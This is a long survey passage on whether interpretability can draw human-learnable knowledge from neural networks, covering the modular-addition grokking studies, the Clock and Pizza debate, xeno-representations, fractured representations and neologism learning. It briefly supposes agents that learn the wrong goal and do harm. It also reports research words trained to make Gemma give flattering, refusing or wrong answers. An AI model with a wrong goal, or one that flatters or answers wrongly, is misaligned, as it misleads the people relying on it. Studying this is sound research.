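None of the four steps guarantees that what people extract is true. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which reports the company's best-known medical finding, acknowledges that interpretability can identify what drives a model's predictions but can't show whether that is biology or an artefact.

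### Knowledge without action

Olah's interest in microscopes comes partly from concern about safety. Many people who worry about advanced AI assume that developers will build agents, systems that act in the world to pursue goals. An agent that has learned the wrong goal may do harm before anyone notices. With a microscope, the network only makes predictions, and people study it and decide for themselves what to do. A mistaken idea in the network can still cause harm, but only after a person reads it, believes it and acts on it.

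This is also meant to be safer than asking a powerful system for answers. Someone who understands the knowledge behind an answer can judge whether it makes sense, rather than having to trust it or find a separate way to check it. AlphaZero is not a microscope in Olah's sense, because it learned by choosing actions, though these were only moves on a board.

The main doubt is whether anyone would settle for a microscope. An agent can act immediately on what it has learned, but people have to read a microscope before they can use its knowledge. Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents. He ranked microscopes last in importance among four ways interpretability could make AI safer, after checking models for faults before release, designing them with more understanding, and giving them feedback on how they reach their answers. Hubinger suggests that developers might stick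 with microscopes for a while if the leading group were far ahead of its rivals, though this is optimistic.

Another worry is that better tools for reading networks will help developers build more powerful systems, including agents. Olah accepts that they probably will, but he is betting that the benefit is larger, because the same understanding would let people design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error. The tools also do nothing to stop people from misusing what they learn.

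### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small network that had learned addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. The team trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

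The method the team found inside the network is easier to follow on a five-hour clock, with the numbers 0 to 4 spaced 72° apart around a circle. To work out 3 + 4, the method gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(7 − c)/5). A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to 2, the only answer that differs from 7 by a multiple of 5.

| Answer c | 7 − c | Angle | Score |
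|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 360° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The answer 2 wins, as it should, because 7 is 5 + 2.

The table cheats a little by starting from 7, when the network has only the symbols for 3 and 4. Training gave the network a table that turns each symbol a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Here w is 72°. The network can then get the coordinates of the sum from two identities found in any trigonometry textbook:

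cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The point for 3 is (−0.81, −0.59) and the point for 4 is (0.31, −0.95). Applying the identities to these points gives (−0.81, 0.59), the point for 2. A third identity of the same kind compares this point with the point for each c and produces the scores in the table.

On a clock with 113 hours, a single circle barely separates neighbouring numbers. The right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, with w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first, each step from one number to the next goes 14 places around the circle instead of one. The scores from all five circles peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

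### How the team confirmed the method

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's numbers rose and fell in regular waves. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the table the network uses for its input symbols. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were significantly present, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

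They then followed the computation through the network. The last stage, which turns activations into scores, depended almost entirely on ten directions in activation space, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The functions cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations along these directions. A weighted sum of five cosines, like the one in the table, explained 95% of the variation in all the network's scores.

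So far this shows only that the pattern is present, so the team removed pieces to find out whether the network uses it. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise. Removing only the ten directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These results are much stronger evidence that the network uses the pattern than a probe can provide.

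Later papers report the same result. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, replicated it for addition modulo 113, though two of the three had worked on the original. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, and confirms it by altering the parameters. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the circular layout appears consistently across studies of modular addition. A standard account of trained classifiers predicts that the 113 answers should spread over 112 dimensions, one fewer than the number of answers, whereas a circle needs only two.

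### Memorising first, generalising later

The network did not use this method at first. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on the sums it had trained on but remained bad at all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure them at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network relied on memorised answers and did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, although its test results hardly changed. The memorised part faded only afterwards, and the test results then suddenly improved. Someone watching only the outputs would have seen little sign of change for most of this time.

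This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, that training can replace memorised cases with a general method. But the networks made this change only under some pressure towards small parameters. The team used weight decay, which applies this pressure constantly, like the last term in AlphaZero's training formula. The pressure favoured the general method because that method could produce the same results with smaller parameters.

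Researchers are still working out why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that training need not discover waves just because a network can add with them, and looks for the cause in the statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies simpler two-layer networks and describes a competition between frequencies inside each neuron, the unit that computes a single activation. Every frequency is present by chance at the start, and the one that begins strongest and best aligned grows fastest and suppresses the others. If the same is true of the network that adds modulo 113, its frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 result from its random starting values, and it would be a mistake to take them for a discovery about arithmetic.

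### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and concluded that some used a different method. They called the method described above the Clock, because it adds two angles, and the new one the Pizza.

In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. To add 3 and 4 on the five-hour circle, it starts with points at 216° and 288°, whose midpoint lies in the direction 252°. For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 72°. Doubling either angle gives 144°, the position of 2. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, like identifying a pair of opposite pizza slices.

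The Clock needs to multiply numbers that depend on the inputs, while the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which are easier for this kind of network to compute. But if the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the Pizza's line is hard to identify. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza therefore multiplies the score for the right answer by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2.

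Zhong and colleagues used this factor to distinguish the two methods. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they held constant. Attention sets how much the network takes from each input, and it can perform the multiplication that the Clock needs. In the constant-attention network, the scores depended heavily on the difference between the inputs. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network also made up for the Pizza's weakness by using several circles, getting 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

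### The search for a common algorithm

Two studies from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that networks trained on the same sums learn related methods. If the methods were unrelated, examining one network would reveal little about another.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets people find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that belongs to all the groups. The groups have no exact boundaries, so the method also works for a prime like 113, which can't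 be split into smaller factors.

If this account is right, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern over a wide range of moduli. However, their algorithm is a general template that both the Clock and the Pizza fit, so it explains what the networks have in common but not how any particular network does the addition.

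In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of newly trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one described as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. The supposed Clock network combined its inputs almost exactly as the Pizza network did, by adding the two points. The paper concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

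If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the most famous example of a fully understood network was partly misunderstood. But their challenge is limited, because they worked with modulus 59 rather than the original network for 113, and they dispute only the middle of the computation. In all the accounts, the network puts the numbers on circles and the scores peak where the waves line up. The removal experiments don't depend on how the network gets from the circles to the scores.

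He and colleagues also consider the explanation of the last stage incomplete, because earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine to give the right answer. In their two-layer networks, each neuron handles one frequency and is noisy by itself. The neurons for a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel, as in a majority vote.

### The addition network and the five requirements

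The addition network clearly meets three of the five requirements for a full "yes". The structure is present, the network uses it, and it is true, since the identities are theorems and anyone can check all 12,769 sums.

The example doesn't reveal new mathematics, since mathematicians have known these identities for centuries. The closest to an exception is the Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues say nobody had described before, but it depends on an equally old rule for adding two cosines. The researchers discovered that the network used this mathematics, which is a fact about the network rather than about numbers.

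People can almost certainly learn the method, since the example with five hours needs only a calculator. But learning it wouldn't help them, because anyone who can subtract 113 already has a better way to do these sums. The case would therefore not pass Michie's ultra-strong test.

The network was also no better at its task than a person, so the case can't support the first step of the argument. It does support the second and third steps, that training can produce a compact general method and that researchers can find it, which is what a test on a familiar object should establish. But Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort. Specialists were still disputing part of it almost three years later.

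They also had the advantage of studying a familiar subject. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* says it uses modular addition because researchers already have a good idea of what a good solution should look like. Nanda and colleagues saw regular waves, and mathematicians already had a tool for taking waves apart. If the network had used previously unknown mathematics, they would not have known which tool to apply.

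## The view that the knowledge is there but beyond human concepts

Nanda and colleagues could understand the addition network because mathematicians had worked out its trigonometry centuries earlier. Another network might contain equally real knowledge that people can't understand, because it is too complicated to summarise or matches no concept they have. Such knowledge would meet the first four requirements for a full "yes" but fail the fifth, that people can learn it.

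### Sutton's claim about the contents of minds

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that breakthroughs in AI eventually come from search and learning, not from the human-centred approaches that researchers prefer. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as computing power grows. Sutton added that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

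The change from Deep Blue to AlphaZero fits Sutton's history well. But his remark is mainly advice about how to build systems, and it doesn't rule out learning something by looking inside a system afterwards. A student can learn a lot from a grammar of English even though no grammar captures the whole language. Backgammon players likewise learned from TD-Gammon to split instead of slotting, without understanding the rest of what the program had learned.

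Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future systems to learn mainly from their own actions and the results. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. A system that learns how to think from experience might find a better one, perhaps using continuous quantities instead of words. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. Silver and Sutton report that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from mathematicians.

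They also imagine systems trained to imitate the human thought of earlier periods. One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Neither could have gone further without testing its ideas against the world. Today's concepts presumably have limits too. But in both cases people eventually formed better concepts and taught them to others, so the example shows that human concepts are limited at any given time, not that they are permanently limited.

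Silver and Sutton discuss interpretability in only one sentence, where they accept that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They also credit AlphaZero with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. If they are right about AlphaZero, people can learn at least some of what a machine learns without human examples.

### The two-bishops endgame

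Chess players met a version of this problem in the 1980s, in the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. Thompson had solved every position by exhaustive computation rather than learning, and anyone with access to the resulting database could look up a best move.

Endgame specialists then tried to turn the database into rules players could use. John Roycroft, a British authority on the endgame, studied it at length and had only partial success. Some parts of the win made sense, such as driving the king and knight out of the corner formation players had long trusted. In other parts, the best moves had no purpose a player could name, although each one brought the win closer.

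People can therefore have knowledge that is complete, certain and open to inspection, and still be unable to use it without the machine. It is less clear how far this applies to neural networks. Five different pieces can be arranged on a chessboard in about 900 million ways. The database records an answer for each arrangement, apart from mirror images and illegal positions, so it does not need general ideas. A network has to handle positions that were not in its training data, so there is more reason to expect it to contain something more compact than a list of answers.

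### Locating a representation and saying what it means

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that a language model represents and uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It calls these distinctions "xeno-representations". A system could be far more capable than people, have goals that nobody intended, or produce ideas that nobody was likely to think of, without having any xeno-representations, because people could still understand all of these things once someone had explained them.

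The proposal depends on separating identification from interpretation. Researchers have identified a representation when they can find it reliably, measure it, and change it with predictable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say what it is about. They have done both for refusal, which they linked to a direction in language models' activations. A model refuses more requests when they add this direction and far fewer when they remove it.

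Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature for which only identification succeeds. It responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call it "violated expectation", but the model could be following a rule that this label only approximates.

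Smell is a real and somewhat similar case. Researchers have trained a network to place odour molecules on a map according to how similar they smell to people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the map also predicts responses in distantly related species. Many languages have few words for smells, but researchers can use the map without first naming its dimensions.

The notation in this work resembles that of Schut and colleagues but means something different. M is everything that a model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can relate to their own concepts, and X = M \ H is the remainder, the xeno-representations. X contains only what people lack the concepts to express, whereas the machine-unique knowledge that Schut and colleagues looked for includes anything people don't know yet, even if they could learn it quickly.

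It is therefore unclear whether X includes concepts that people lack now but could form later. Pierucci and colleagues define X by the concepts available to people, but they also hope that people will eventually understand some xeno-representations. If X includes everything people have no concept for yet, then it once included entropy, which engineering students now learn in a term. If X includes only what people could never grasp, it is hard to see what evidence would show that something belongs in it.

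### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. A layer's state consists of its activations, and each property of the layer's possible states corresponds to the set of states that have it. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions would fit into one infinite numbered list. Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set do not fit into such a list. If a layer has infinitely many possible states, some of their properties must therefore have no description.

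Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and in principle a person could describe any of them by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that for real networks the problem is the length of the descriptions. A layer of ten numbers, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. A keyboard with 100 symbols can produce only 10²⁰⁰ different strings of 100 characters, so almost none of these properties can be described in 100 characters.

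But the same calculation gives ten light switches about 10³⁰⁸ properties. Nearly all of these are arbitrary lists of states with no pattern, and nothing in training favors using them. A real network's parameters and the procedure for running it are also a finite description of whatever it computes. The argument shows that indescribable properties exist in the infinite case, but not that any trained network uses one, which Pierucci and colleagues call an empirical question. The shortest useful description may still be too long for a person, which is close to Sutton's claim.

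People can't always use a short description, either. "The positions from which the side with two bishops can force a win" is short and exact, and every chess player understands it, but it didn't help anyone who had to find the moves.

### A search that starts from the model

The case for this view is stronger on research methods. Probes require labels, and many other methods also start from a concept that people have already named. These methods therefore mostly find familiar concepts, and their results provide little evidence about what else a network contains. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens.

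They propose reversing the order of work: researchers would first look for recurring structure, then test what it does, and only then ask what it means. A good candidate would appear reliably across a defined range of contexts, and changing it would have reproducible effects. Attempts to label it would produce weak or inconsistent descriptions even though the structure stayed the same.

The test of whether a candidate matters to the model is

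P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where Z is the candidate, δ is a deliberate change to it and Y is something measurable in the output. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Y need not be meaningful to anyone. It could be the chance that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". A second test replaces the candidate's value with a reference value, which researchers have to justify because setting something to zero doesn't necessarily remove what it represents.

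Large changes of almost any kind disrupt a model, so the experimenters would compare their results with the effects of random changes of the same size. They would also look for candidates in one set of data and test them on another, using a procedure they had fixed beforehand. Otherwise, if they tried enough structures and outcomes, they would find some striking pairs by chance. Researchers could then check which representations lie near the candidate and whether some operation reliably combines it with another to give a third.

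Pierucci and colleagues have not yet found a xeno-representation in this way. Their examples are hypothetical, with invented names such as "echoid" and "latent attractor". The requirement that labels fail is the weakest part of the plan. Networks often pack several ordinary concepts into the same activations. Such a mixture would be hard to label, and so would a familiar concept from a subject the researchers didn't know. The programme could produce good candidates, but it couldn't establish that no human concept will ever fit them.

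### Two networks that draw the same skull

Knowledge might also fail to reach people because the network never put it together in one place. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They compare such representations to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same calculation into many files with slight differences. A "unified factored representation", the opposite, handles each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart.

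The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site produced a new generation with small random changes. A small network drew each image by computing the colour of each point from its position (x, y and distance from the centre). Researchers can therefore see everything the network does in one picture, and they can also draw the activity of each neuron inside it as a picture.

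Visitors bred one image of a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers with random starting parameters. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull point by point, and the resulting picture was effectively identical to the original.

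The two networks were very different internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and particular neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single parameter could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network was fragmented, with no representation of the two sides as symmetrical in any of its 12 layers, and the symmetry appeared only in the final picture. Changing its parameters distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

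Kumar and colleagues considered whether the second network's representation was tidy and only looked messy because its concepts didn't line up with individual neurons. They tried another set of directions and also changed many parameters at once in random directions. The difference between the networks remained, and it appeared again with two other Picbreeder images and with a more standard type of neuron.

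The network trained to produce an image of a skull is a discouraging example for anyone hoping to extract knowledge from networks. The image is visibly symmetrical, but a researcher who searched the network for a concept of symmetry would find almost nothing to extract. Similarly, a network's behavior could follow an unknown law of nature even though no single part of the network represents that law.

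They explain the difference by the order in which each network acquired its features. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Training, by contrast, went directly toward the finished picture. An earlier study partly supports this explanation. When researchers ran Picbreeder's own evolutionary method with a fixed target picture and no people choosing, it produced more bloated networks.

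But that study removed the human visitors and added a fixed goal at the same time, so we can't tell from it which change was responsible. The visitors may have bred networks that make sense to people. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which also uses Picbreeder networks as examples of good organisation, describes the site as favouring representations whose variations people find compelling. If human selection made the networks readable, the Picbreeder skull shows that a readable solution exists, but a system that learns without people might not be especially likely to find it.

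### How far the skull carries to large models

Drawing one skull is a very small task, and Kumar and colleagues describe their evidence about large models only as suggestive. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o, tested in April 2025, could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the words in the same positions in a sentence. It could also draw a man with an extra thumb, but not an ape with one.

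These tests involve few attempts, and the models are now old. They also test outputs, and the skull example showed that outputs don't reveal how a network is organised. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the chickens, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have unified its arithmetic or only learned enough separate cases to cover the gap. This is a fair point, but it means that neither success nor failure on such questions can settle the matter.

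Studies of networks' internals are more relevant. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had learned to keep track of the board. Later work concluded that it did so with many local rules, such as one that applied only if a player had just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied. Anthropic's researchers found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule about the approximate size of the numbers. Both networks gave good answers but had no single procedure like the one a textbook would give.

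The network that adds modulo 113 is evidence on the other side, because training replaced its memorised answers with a compact general method. Kumar and colleagues accept that this can happen but suspect it is hard to produce without just the right settings. They also think a network trained on enough skulls, perhaps trillions, could conceivably learn that skulls are symmetrical, but they leave such experiments for future work.

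They expect a network's ideas to be most fractured where data are scarce, even if plentiful data unifies them elsewhere. Data are scarce at the edge of human knowledge, where a discovery would be most valuable. The worry is probably smaller for a program like AlphaZero, which can generate as many games as its designers can pay for, than for a network that learns from a limited number of experiments.

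### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, but think that people can communicate with machines by inventing words, as they do with each other. Chess players, for example, talk about forks and pins because describing each pattern from scratch would take too long. A new word can be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse, and people can combine it with existing words.

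A new word may also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches the human one. In 2017 OpenAI's researchers found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own name, such as sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

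One objection is that new words are unnecessary because a longer description in existing words can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible in principle, but ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. They also accept that naming something is not the same as understanding it. A learner must already know enough to grasp a new concept with help, which is why they think chess champions were good pupils for AlphaZero's concepts.

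Their method adds a word w to a language model's vocabulary. The model converts every word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Training adjusts only the embedding of the new word, E_w, and leaves the rest of the model as it was:

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a request that contains the new word, y_c is the desired kind of answer, y_r is another kind, and the loss L falls as the model comes to prefer y_c. Without the new word in the request, the model behaves exactly as before.

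In one small experiment, Hewitt and colleagues taught Google's Gemma model a new word for varied answers, then had it guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds 69% of the time within ten guesses, but the ordinary model kept choosing 5 and 7 and would succeed only about 20% of the time even after a hundred guesses. Its guesses became much more varied when the new word was used.

Another experiment passed information from machine to human, the direction that matters for discovery. Gemma scored its own answers to a set of questions, and the team trained a new word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for ones that were "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" the word. The former were effusive and the latter were refusals. People can learn something about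 Gemma's preferences from this result, but hardly anything about the world.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly and asked the model to explain its new words. They trained one word for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples per word, and tested the words on 100 new questions. To check an explanation, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. The scores below show how far the model moved from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

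| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description of the word | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For one-sentence answers, 98% means the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to about 2. The descriptions usually worked, although the model had never seen a definition of any of the words. But a description can apparently work without being quite right. One explanation of the word for wrong answers mentions truncated sentences and missing words, but not that the answers are wrong.

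In an informal trial, the team asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, and one suggestion was "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't. The models shared a meaning that people had not noticed, but the team could explain it in a sentence once they had found it.

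Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were human ones chosen by the researchers. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma learned to produce such answers on request, which putting about ten examples in the prompt generally failed to achieve. In that case one model learned about another, and neither team tested whether learning one of the new words let a person do something they couldn't do before.

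## The view that outputs teach and internals need not be read

Backgammon players learned from TD-Gammon that splitting was better than slotting by looking at the program's scores and trying splitting in tournaments, where they did well with it. Nobody opened the network to learn this. Perhaps most teaching by machines can work this way. A network produces a move, a prediction or a proof, people check it by means they already trust, and only engineers need to care how the network arrived at it. People could then learn something new and true without anyone establishing what the network represents or uses.

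### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science often call trained networks opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) locates the opacity in the trained network itself, because nobody can survey all the factors that determine its behaviour. The training procedure is not mysterious, and students in a first course on machine learning often have to program parts of it.

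Some philosophers have concluded that scientists can't properly justify what they learn from such a network. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks these philosophers have overlooked how scientists use networks. He relies on a distinction that goes back at least to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. The context of discovery covers how people come to think of a claim, and the context of justification covers their reasons for accepting it. A chemist who thinks of a molecule's structure in a dream still has to test it in the laboratory, and if it passes, its origin in a dream is no reason to reject it.

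In Duede's scheme, researchers suppose that an unknown function f connects two sets of quantities, X and Y. They collect examples and train a network on them to get an approximation, f̂. They study how f̂ behaves, then form and revise a hypothesis, f*, that they can state. Finally, they justify f* by means other than those that produced it. The network's record of accurate predictions is a good enough reason to pursue f*, and researchers need nothing more from the network at that stage.

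Duede's main scientific example is a 2018 study of earthquakes. Geophysicists had good laws for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but not for where they occur. Researchers divided the planet into small tiles and trained a network to predict from a main shock which tiles would have an aftershock within a year. Given one tile that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the network scored the first higher 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory and 50% for guessing.

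The researchers then compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. According to Duede, none of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs, and there is no reason to think the network represents them explicitly. He doesn't think this matters, because the revised theory is what needs justifying, and geophysicists can test it against earthquakes. His other example is a theorem about knots, which mathematicians found with a network's help, though their proof doesn't rely on the network.

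The aftershock study shows that people can extract structure by studying outputs alone. But the researchers found the three quantities by going through a list already used in geophysics. This method could reveal a new role for a known quantity, but not a quantity that nobody had defined. Studying outputs therefore has the same limitation as using probes.

Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat the output as the finding, as with a medical diagnosis or a predicted protein structure. Past accuracy gives some reason to believe such an output, but most sciences usually require stronger evidence. His argument therefore works best where people have a practical way to check the output independently.

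### When an opaque model gives understanding

People may be justified in believing a claim and still understand little about why it is true. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher at Utrecht University, asks when an opaque model can also help them understand why. She argues that opacity is mostly the wrong thing to worry about.

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* starts with a model whose workings are fully known. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although the rule required only 30% of a coin's neighbours to be like it. The model explains how a city could become segregated without institutional racism, but studying the coins for longer wouldn't explain why any actual city is segregated. That would take evidence that people's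 preferences about their neighbours influence where they move, and researchers found some only years later.

Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of outside evidence connecting a model to the world. When link uncertainty is high, people can learn from the model only how something might happen. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque but differ in how strong that evidence is.

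The first network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white skin in the training pictures. If the network detects a new visual pattern, doctors have some idea what to do with it.

The second model, "Deep patient", predicts diseases from medical records. Its accuracy shows that a single model can predict many diseases, but not why a given marker is associated with a given disease. It was oddly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of the tests didn't distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. People found this likely artefact by looking at where the outputs were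 wrong.

The third network classified people as gay or straight from their photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan considers the link far too weak to support any conclusion about causes.

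I would not count Sullivan as a full supporter of leaving internals unread.

Sullivan holds that scientists need at least a high-level idea of which features a model relies on. One image classifier separated dogs from wolves by detecting snow in the background. A saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the model's answer, can expose this kind of mistake. She later repeats that the higher-level features matter rather than the inner details. Her view allows a little reading of the network if it helps people connect the model to the world.

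Other philosophers object that her claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding. They argue that if understanding a disease means having an explanation of it, then people need to understand the model that is supposed to provide the explanation. There is also disagreement about what kind of model a network is. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares networks to highly idealised toy models like Schelling's, while Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats them as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it.

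### Oracles, microscopes and muses

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) argue that even if an oracle correctly predicted the result of every experiment in physics and chemistry, scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. They borrow a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculations. By this standard AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was still an oracle in 2022, because people couldn't use it to reason about a new protein without running it again.

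Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways a computer can contribute to understanding. As a "computational microscope", it shows people something no experiment can yet reach, such as the movements of the coronavirus's spike protein. As a "resource of inspiration", it produces something surprising that people then explain. As an "agent of understanding", it would itself understand the subject. After reviewing the literature and questioning dozens of scientists, they found examples of the first two but none of the third.

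In one of their examples of inspiration, a computer search for the structure of ammonia (NH₃) at high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised spontaneous ionisation in this output, a process familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases, and themselves generalised it into a principle that chemists can apply without a simulation.

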